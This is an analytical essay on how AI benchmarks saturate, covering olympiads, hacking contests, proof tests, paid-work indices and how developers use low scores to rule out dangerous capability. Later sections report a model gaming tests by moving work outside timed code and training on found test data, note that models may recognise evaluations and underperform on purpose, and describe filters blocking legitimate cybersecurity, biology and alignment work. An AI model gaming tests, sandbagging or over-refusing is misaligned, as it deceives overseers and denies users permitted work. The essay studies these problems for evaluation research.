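The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems and nine hours over two days to solve them. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six, but took two to three days. In 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026 two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced the first perfect scores by AI, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

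In 2025 the IMO's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its entry, as The Himalaya Times (2025) reported. The IMO had coordinated with AI developers for the first time that year and agreed on a publication date, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). OpenAI still published its result on the Saturday, two days before Google. In 2026 companies received the problems after the students had finished, worked to a time limit and sent their solutions to the IMO for grading. An investor, Deedy Das, also gave the problems to four other models and reported 42 points for each. That brought the number of systems with full marks to six, so the contest is saturated.

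At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12. Google's solved 10, including one that no human team solved (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*). The systems followed ICPC rules under the organisers' supervision but did not compete alongside the teams, VentureBeat reported. In OpenAI's entry, GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission, according to The Decoder.

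In 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at AtCoder, another programming contest. At that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 of 600 points, while the best student scored 498.27 (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

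The students' scores also make it easier to compare results from different years. The gold threshold, which depends on how well contestants do, fell from 438.3 points in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, so the second set of problems was probably harder. A system that scored 500 in both years would therefore probably have improved. New question sets for language models rarely allow this kind of correction, because nobody pays hundreds of gifted people to take each new version.

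The students have carried on much as before. MAA (2026), the Mathematical Association of America, reported record numbers of countries and contestants at the 2026 IMO. Beckett Bradford, a high school student in New York, sees little effect on supervised contests. But Canada had a take-home test that could lead to a place on its IMO team, and one year only a perfect score was enough to advance. The organisers suspected cheating and discontinued it, as Bradford (2026) recounts in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*

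### Capture the flag

Hacking contests have had more trouble because many take place online, where contestants can use AI without anyone noticing. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden pieces of text called flags. In the usual "Jeopardy" format, a team earns a set number of points for each challenge it solves.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) called this format "a solved game" for well-built AI agents. The team behind the paper had just come first at a contest called NeuroGrid with an agent that captured 41 of 45 flags. That first place was evidently among AI teams, because a human team solved all 36 of the same challenges and the best AI team solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). (The two counts differ because some challenges had more than one flag.) The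 human baseline again depends on which humans are included, since teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%.

Stronger models came out within months. Michael Debono of the security firm OtterSec wrote that since OpenAI's GPT-5.5, models could solve on the first try anything that players used to consider medium-hard. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026), he attributes the problem to scoring. A challenge is either solved or not, so every team has the same maximum score. Once AI brings most teams close to that maximum, the contest is saturated in the strict sense. It was supposed to rank people, but the remaining differences between teams reflect luck or the size of their computing budgets.

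Results from Hack The Box, the company that ran NeuroGrid, fit this account. In its yearly Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The company also changed the challenges and the mix of entrants, so AI may not explain the whole rise.

### Bans, separate divisions and new games

CTF organisers have tried several remedies for AI use. One contest, LakeCTF, held at the Swiss university EPFL, banned AI completely in 2026. The organisers could enforce the ban because the final's 80 players were all in one place for the day. One of the contest's founders told EPFL (2026) that everyone enjoyed seeing how teams differed in skill and preparation.

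Organisers of online contests can't watch players like this. UMassCTF (2026) ran a separate "Old Fashioned" division, where players could ask a chatbot questions but not hand it a whole challenge. The division relied on players' honesty and offered no prizes, since a prize would have rewarded cheating. According to *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams*, the organisers of BYUCTF 2026 checked for cheating afterwards and had to disqualify 65 teams to get a top ten made up of teams they hadn't caught cheating.

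Others created separate contests for AI. In CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF*, entrants build an agent that solves challenges with no human help, so the contest is a benchmark again. OtterSec put $100,000 into new formats that score teams relative to one another. In one, teams had to take apart a shooting game's software and write bots to beat the other teams' bots. Relative scoring has no fixed ceiling, because a better opponent always leaves something to improve. But results from different years aren't directly comparable, since the 2027 winner may face stronger or weaker opponents than the 2026 winner did.

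Chess went through this earlier. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and free programs now play far better than any person. People still hold world championships, with strict rules against electronic devices, and games between people are still interesting even though a phone could beat both players. Programs compete separately. The strongest would draw most games from the normal starting position, so the organisers of the main computer championship use prepared openings that often favour one side. Human chess stopped being a test of machines decades ago but lost little as a sport. Adapting is harder for hacking contests, because much of their value was in teaching beginners through online play.

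### Problems with no published answer

Research mathematics was an obvious source of harder problems. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has hard problems with known answers, sorted into four tiers of difficulty. According to the references in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a review found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, and Epoch AI revised 135 of them and removed 12. The group also keeps a separate set of problems that no mathematician has solved, chosen so that a program can check a proposed answer. This avoids errors in an answer key, though the checking program could still be wrong.

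Most mathematics can't be checked so easily, because the answer is a proof. First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, handles this much as CASP handles proteins. Researchers contribute problems from their own work that they have solved but not yet published. The problems are therefore new to the models, but the organisers know each one has a solution.

| Batch | Who ran the AI systems | Who judged the proofs | Results out of 10 |
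|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | anyone | informal online discussion | at least 6, all entrants together |
| June 2026 | the organisers | at least two referees per proof | best system 6, all four together 7 |
| October 2026 | the organisers | two or three referees per proof | best system 9 |

The first batch showed why the organisers needed control. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some of the AI proofs were nearly impossible to check and that nobody could tell how much help the models had received. OpenAI wrote that for some problems it had submitted the best of a few attempts, as judged by people.

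In the second batch, the organisers ran four publicly available systems themselves, and about 30 mathematicians judged the proofs (Abouzaid and Srivastava, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The best system, from ETH Zurich, used several chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. In the third batch, the organisers gave each system 24 hours and one submission per problem. An incorrect proof could earn a negative score, while a blank earned zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this scoring counts the referee's wasted effort as part of the result. A system called ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system built on Claude Opus 5.5 solved three and left five blank.

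The rise from six to nine may reflect rapid progress, but each batch had only ten problems. If two equally good systems each tried ten problems and solved 15 in total, a split at least as uneven as six and nine would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The problems and scoring rules also changed between June and October, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches. The organisers could fix part of this by running the best June system on the October problems, as CASP does with old programs.

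The June problems can't be reused in the same way because their solutions are now public. Anyone can still try the old problems, but the grading is usually weaker. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own system on the third batch after the answers came out, and had a language model compare the results with those answers, without reviewing the proofs.

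Nobody knows in advance how hard such a problem will be for AI, either. Three of the June problems were not solved by any of the four systems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Nature that it was unclear whether these three were harder than the others, though they tended to be further from anything in the literature (*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi, 2026). Several systems solved another problem by adapting an earlier paper, in places copying its phrases without citing it.

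Another risk with open problems is that some have already been solved without anyone noticing. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing solutions in papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Finding them was useful, but it showed an ability to search the literature rather than to solve open problems.

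### Counting the failures

By August 2026, OpenAI had published proofs for ten problems on which the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

How much the ten proofs show about the model depends heavily on how many problems OpenAI tried. If it tried only those ten, the model solved every problem, at a cost of at most $2,000 each. If it tried 100 at the same price per problem, the model solved 10% of them, and each solution cost up to $20,000 once the failures are included.

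In its next release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

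That 9% includes partial progress as well as full solutions, so the rate of complete solutions is lower. The model may well be capable of more, because one prompt per problem does little to draw out its ability. The rate also depends on who picked the problems, since a list of neglected questions would produce a higher percentage than a list of famous ones.

To repeat the exercise with a later model, evaluators need to know which problems the first one failed to solve. They can reuse each of the roughly 3,600 unsolved problems until someone publishes a solution to it. These problems are harder on average than the original list because the easier ones are gone. A better model might solve only 5% of them, which would look like a decline from 9%. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by reporting the cumulative share of the original 4,000 that models have solved, but only if someone publishes the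 whole list and records every attempt.

### Tests made from paid work

Mathematics is a narrow sample of what people do. Benchmark designers can also take hard tasks from the labour market, where a client has already decided the result is worth paying for.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the accompanying files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. The score is the share of projects where they say yes.

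The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index still separates these models easily, and the top score is 59 points short of 100%. The highest achievable score is probably lower than 100%, though. If the client hired a second professional for the same project, judges would sometimes prefer the first one's work, so even good freelancers might not get a perfect score.

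OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations, written by experienced professionals. Other professionals compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch did at least as well as the person on nearly half the tasks. A month later, the best agent scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the choice of work. A GDPval task typically supplies everything the model needs and ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are often longer and may require animation or 3D models, so either score alone would have been a poor guide to how close AI was to doing paid work.

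In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that GDPval is out of date because its tasks come from before AI agents were common. Their test, released in November 2026, covers 11 fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. They deliberately leave out other fields, such as government and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Almost every model scores zero on the finance and legal tasks, so those two parts are currently too hard to rank models.

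Some low scores on GDPx are due mainly to safety classifiers, filters that block requests on dangerous subjects, rather than to a lack of ability. The classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes stop the models from working on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those three fields. A company choosing a model wants the score with the filters on, since that is the product it would buy, but that score would mislead a regulator who wants to know what the model could do without them.

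Results from tests of paid work stay fairly comparable over time while the projects remain private, because later models get the same briefs and are judged against the same finished work. But the professionals' work isn't updated, and a freelancer who uses AI in 2026 may deliver better work than one did in 2025. The 41.3% figure is therefore not the share of today's freelance jobs that AI could do without the client noticing a difference. Independent scoring is possible but slow, since people have to open and judge every animation and floor plan.

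### How much warning they give

Unsolved problems have nearly unlimited headroom, because mathematicians can always ask harder questions. But they provide little lead time, because a model that solves one already has the ability being tested. If the solution is itself dangerous, such as a way to break a cipher that protects bank transfers, the first success also provides the means to do harm.

Public results can also lag behind what the laboratories have. First Proof limited its second batch to publicly available systems, which excluded Google's mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nature reported in a June headline that humans outperform AI at the test, but a month earlier an unreleased OpenAI model had settled an 80-year-old question posed by Erdős. In the February batch, companies' internal efforts had also far outperformed their public models,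 according to Howlett in Scientific American. Restricting the test to public systems lets outsiders repeat it, but anyone who wants early warning also needs to know about the systems that aren't public.

There is a good argument that a collection of problems can give warning even though a single solution can't. Problems vary in difficulty, so a steadily improving model should solve a growing share of them, and people can extrapolate the trend. At the IMO, the best AI systems solved four problems in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026. A straight line through the first two results would have predicted the third. (It was partly luck, since the 2024 system had needed days.)

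On the Remote Labor Index, such a forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose someone in November 2026 wants to know when the best score will reach 80%. The score has risen by 38.8 points in about 13 months, and a straight line at that pace reaches 80% in another 13 months. On the logistic curve that usually describes test scores, capability has risen by about 3.3 units over the same period, and if that pace continues, the score will reach 80% in about seven months. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and neither forecast allows for progress speeding up. Regular results from many models would narrow the range. Measures of task length, covered in a later section, extend the same idea to tasks sorted by how long they take people.

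Extrapolation works best when the test closely resembles the harm. Someone worried about freelancers losing work could have started watching the index at 2.5% and had about a year before it passed 40%. The same curve is much less useful to someone worried about biological weapons, because nobody knows what score on architecture and animation projects would correspond to the ability to make such a weapon.

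## How low scores were used to rule out danger

For most tests of dangerous knowledge, nobody knows which score means that a model is dangerous. For years AI developers didn't need to know, because their models failed those tests. A model that can't do something easier than the dangerous task presumably can't do the dangerous task either. Evaluators call it a rule-out when they infer from a low score that a model is below a capability threshold.

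Anthropic's written policy let the company proceed when a model scored low. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to add stronger safeguards. The first version, from 2023, had committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI.

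### The steps of the argument

Written out, a rule-out has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Causing the harm requires skill X.
2. A model with skill X would do well on the test.
3. The evaluators got the model to show its full ability.
4. The model scored low.
5. So the model lacks skill X and lies below the threshold.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but each of them can fail.

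The first fails if there is another route to the harm. Anthropic reasons that a model could speed up AI research dramatically only if it could replace many senior researchers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, Anthropic concedes that a model might instead do this by being extraordinarily good at a few things that matter. It thinks this is unlikely and expects that it would notice. If Anthropic is wrong, a model could fail a test of general research skill and still be past the threshold.

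The second premise fails if a capable model does badly for reasons unrelated to the skill. Anthropic tested whether models could exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the company removed the two most exploitable flaws from the test. From reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model recognised those two as promising and got stuck on them, but explored the other flaws once those two were removed. Its low score would then partly reflect a poor choice of where to spend its time.

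Elicitation, the third premise, has caused the most trouble. In one of Anthropic's AI-research tests, a model has to make a small program for AI chips run faster. The company equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it and a 427-fold speedup with experimental software, so whether it passed either threshold depended on the setup.

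Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected more examples. On one set of AI-research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did, though Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Meta had used its low first score on buffer overflows, described in the first section, to rule out dangerous ability. Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but the score gave no good reason to believe it.

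Even the fourth premise, that the model scored low, needs checking. Anthropic found that it had marked some successful solutions as failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It also found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of text when they could handle a million.

### Why a high score settles so little

A low score can rule out a danger only if causing the harm requires the skill being tested. The skill doesn't have to be enough to cause the harm on its own, so a model that has it may still be harmless.

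An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20%. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 70% of the time, because the test covers only one of the skills that the harm requires. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(dangerous | fail) = (0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.04

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.25

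A fail lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 4%, while a pass raises it only to 25%. Poor elicitation makes a fail less informative. If it causes half of the models that could have passed to fail, a fail lowers the probability only to about 17%.

Once a test is saturated, harmless and dangerous models both pass it every time. A pass then leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at its initial 20%, and there are no failures to learn from.

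If harmless models rarely passed a test, a high score on it would be strong evidence of danger. Such a test would have to closely resemble the harmful act, and nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Developers use written plans and exam questions instead, which leave out laboratory skill, materials and luck.

High scores can also be wrong. On one AI-research test, Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model, and it moved the work outside the part of the program that was timed. On another, a forecasting task, it found the test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the runs its checks flagged.

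### The thresholds

The table paraphrases the three developers' thresholds. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July; OpenAI's come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025; and Google's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI has a High and a Critical level for each risk. In its column, the entry for novel weapons is Critical and the others are High.

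| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use one | gives novices meaningful help in creating one | helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Novel weapons | stands in for the scarce specialists that a well-resourced team would need | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | no separate level |
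| Hacking | none | automates whole operations against fairly well defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | replaces all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | is worth a good mid-career engineer to every researcher | speeds up AI progress substantially, or automates any research team's work at similar cost |

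These thresholds describe effects in the world, not test scores, so someone has to decide which scores count as evidence that a model has crossed one. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine this.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the most precise of its four. It requires the pace of progress to double, so that the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, their combined effect grows 9-fold, and a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. The baseline is the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused the speedup and that the trend points towards further acceleration.

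This definition's weakness is that it gives little advance warning. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. But the pace of progress up to a model's release reflects the work of earlier models, and the new model's contribution becomes visible only in its successors.

### Safeguards as a precaution

In 2025 the developers began to apply stronger safeguards without finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this first, in May, for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make a known weapon, so it added filters for dangerous content and stricter protection against model theft. It kept the ordinary safeguards for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time.

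In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for weapons. OpenAI extended the practice to hacking in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

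Under the precautionary rule, a missing or ambiguous result is now a reason for more protection, whereas before it could be a reason to carry on as usual. A saturated test does less damage under this rule because a false alarm causes some inconvenience, such as filters blocking harmless questions from biologists. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters for hacking currently stop too many legitimate requests.

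The harm to early warning is greater. In a post explaining its February 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes don't show that the risk is high either. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but turning on filters because it was unsure of the risk proved a weak argument for action. Trials with people (covered in a later section) could in principle show whether the risk is high, but they take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

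### The AI-research tests run out

Automated AI research was the last threshold that Anthropic could clearly say its models had not reached. The tests were tasks that would take a skilled engineer hours or days, such as speeding up code or training a simulated four-legged robot. Models that failed these tasks presumably couldn't replace researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exceeded the marks on nearly all of them. Anthropic still concluded, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the model was below the threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

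Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its policy. Version 3.0 still requires the company to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the emphasis moved from ruling out danger to reporting regularly on overall risk. Under the previous version, Anthropic had promised protections that would keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic gave ambiguous tests as one reason for the change, along with slow action by governments and the need for safeguards that no company could build by itself.

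In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. The table compares it with Opus 4.6 on some of the tests that had earlier helped to rule out danger.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (experts' average) | 0.483 | 0.574 |
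| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 300 times (40 hours of expert work) | 190 or 427 times | 399 times |
| Speeding up language-model training | 4 times (4 to 8 hours) | 34 times | 52 times |

The first row shows that crossing a single threshold can mean little. Opus 4.6 was just under it and Mythos Preview just over, but the difference of two-hundredths is too small to separate a safe model from a dangerous one.

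Anthropic wrote that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". It omitted from its report the biology tests that an earlier model had saturated. It also stopped reporting results on AI-research tasks that have a maximum score, because those tasks no longer distinguished recent models from one another. It warned that its judgments increasingly relied on subjective impressions.

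For biology, Anthropic relied on experts who probed the model and on trials with people. For AI research, it relied mainly on the experience of staff who used the model every day, and to whom it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic gave examples of the model's failures, such as a tutorial in which a user kept finding errors after asking the model to check for them. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The staff's impression may well be right, but outsiders can't repeat it or compare it with next year's.

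Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, and the company noted that the policy had not required this decision.

### Thresholds that move

Since then the outcome has been the same for each new model, but the thresholds have changed. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research on 2 April 2026, five days before it published the results for Mythos Preview. The earlier wording could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and the company clarified that it meant the pace. Staff then estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, which would have crossed the threshold if it had measured productivity. Anthropic argues that productivity is a poor measure because testing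 good ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that the model had less than doubled the overall pace of progress.

In July it narrowed the definition again. The threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, however much of the work they do.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, and Anthropic had acknowledged in April that, read literally, it already applied to many models. The new wording requires a model to substitute for scarce world-class expertise. Mythos 5 followed two weeks later, and Anthropic judged that it did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers,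 which would have been hard to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed" under the old wording.

A defender can point out that Anthropic announced the revision in advance and that the new version is wider in one respect. The old threshold concerned weapons far worse than COVID-19, and the new one includes weapons about as bad. "Significantly help" was also too vague to test. But a threshold can't give much warning if the company it binds redefines it as models approach, even if every change is sensible. The developer in this case runs most of the tests, interprets the results and writes the definition. (Outside assessors, the subject of a later section, check some of this.)

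| Model, 2026 | Known weapons | Novel weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | hard to be confident, safeguards applied | not crossed | not crossed |
| Mythos 5, June | treated as crossed | not crossed, much less clear | well below human engineers |
| Opus 5, July | treated as crossed | not crossed | not crossed |
| Mythos 5.1, September | treated as crossed | not crossed, extra safeguards | not crossed |
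| Opus 5.5, September | treated as crossed | not crossed, extra safeguards | not crossed |

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but it restricted access to some advanced biology, as it had for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 notes that the model did not improve on several of the weaknesses cited for Mythos 5.1. These verdicts still use observed failures to rule out danger, in a sense, but experts describe those failures in words, so there is no scale for measuring how quickly the failures are disappearing.

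Anthropic reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. He was much more critical of Anthropic on the AI-research threshold, which he discussed under a heading that accuses the company of gaslighting its readers.

### Two models that looked alike

A saturated test can also make a strong model look like a weaker one. In spring 2026 sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe had followed, so Anthropic seemed to be exaggerating the danger of its model.

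The argument is that because one model did no great harm and the other gets the same scores, the other is probably safe too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the models appeared tied because many of the tests were close to their ceilings and some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

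Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one scale, including newer ones on which scores can still rise. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% ranges (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months) overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Epoch AI nevertheless considers Mythos Preview much better at exploiting flaws, and Anthropic's tests on real software support that view.

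Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic used, in every one of ten attempts, which left no room on that test to measure a stronger model. CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete a whole simulated operation, could still rank three models. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. CyberGym asks a model to reproduce 1,507 past software flaws from short descriptions. Epoch AI found about 5% of the descriptions too vague and suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model that scores 13% would have solved a fifth of the solvable tasks.

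Epoch AI found no unsaturated test for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview became available to some of them. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Without a test that holds the budget fixed, nobody can say how much better the model is at finding flaws.

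### Which result would change the verdict?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that developers published scores without explaining what they implied. OpenAI reported that its model o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests and still placed it below the High level. It also said its models were not succeeding "sufficiently" at professional hacking challenges, though one model had solved 70% of them, and didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient. Google gave no thresholds for its hacking tests. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain which of them mattered. It had called one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, then reported that its next models were below the threshold on the same test, without repeating the warning.

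The complaint is serious because a test that could not have changed a decision is not evidence for that decision. A developer that chooses the passing mark after seeing the score can conclude that a model is not dangerous from almost any result.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published what result it would consider notable on each test. In one exercise, experts rated the model's help with planning an attack from 0 to 4. A rating of 4 from at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, would have been a meaningful sign that the model could help with novel weapons, but none gave it a 4. Readers can check this result against the published threshold, which they couldn't do for most of the 2025 results. However, the model passed several of the published thresholds on the automated tests, and the overall verdict stayed the same.

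In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests can miss new risks and that its best tests change often. Saturation supports this argument, since a threshold set in 2024 would be useless by now. But the change gives the developer more freedom to interpret the results, and outsiders have more need to know how it does so.

A second reply is that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less than it used to, because the safeguards apply anyway. Anthropic says it may spend less time on that question if the matching protections are already in place. This is reasonable for known weapons, since whether the model strictly needs the filters makes little practical difference if they are already on.

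That reply depends on the safeguards working, though. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). As a result, the company downgraded an assessment it had made in February. The lapse shows that the claim "the safeguards apply anyway" can be false for almost a year, though it doesn't show that any contractor sought or got dangerous help.

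The reply also doesn't apply to AI research, because filters on what customers can ask do little about a model that speeds up its own developer's work. Under Anthropic's policy, once a model crosses the AI research threshold, the company must get an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report. The judgment about whether a model has crossed that threshold therefore has practical consequences, and it now depends more than the other threshold judgments on the impressions of the company's own staff.

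### When a model suspects a test

Using a low score to rule out danger assumes that a model performs as well during testing as it would in ordinary use. But models can sometimes distinguish the two, and a model that identifies a likely test of dangerous ability might perform below its ability. A capable model would then get a low score, no matter how good the evaluators' prompts and tools were.

Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on versions of its models without the usual safety training, to avoid ordinary refusals. The version of Mythos 5.1 it used still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks this made no significant difference to its conclusions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

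Low scores are easier to doubt than high ones, because a model can deliberately score below its ability but can score above it only by cheating or remembering the answers. A clear failure used to count as evidence of safety, but a model could fail on purpose.

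## Measuring the length of tasks AI can finish

Regulators and developers want a scale that keeps working after models have passed the individual tests on it. In March 2025, METR proposed sorting tasks by how long they take skilled people and finding the length at which a model starts to fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

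A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons became one of the best-known charts of AI progress, partly because hours are a familiar unit. METR's scale saturated in early 2026, even though hours seem to have no upper limit.

### From working time to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it estimates the length.

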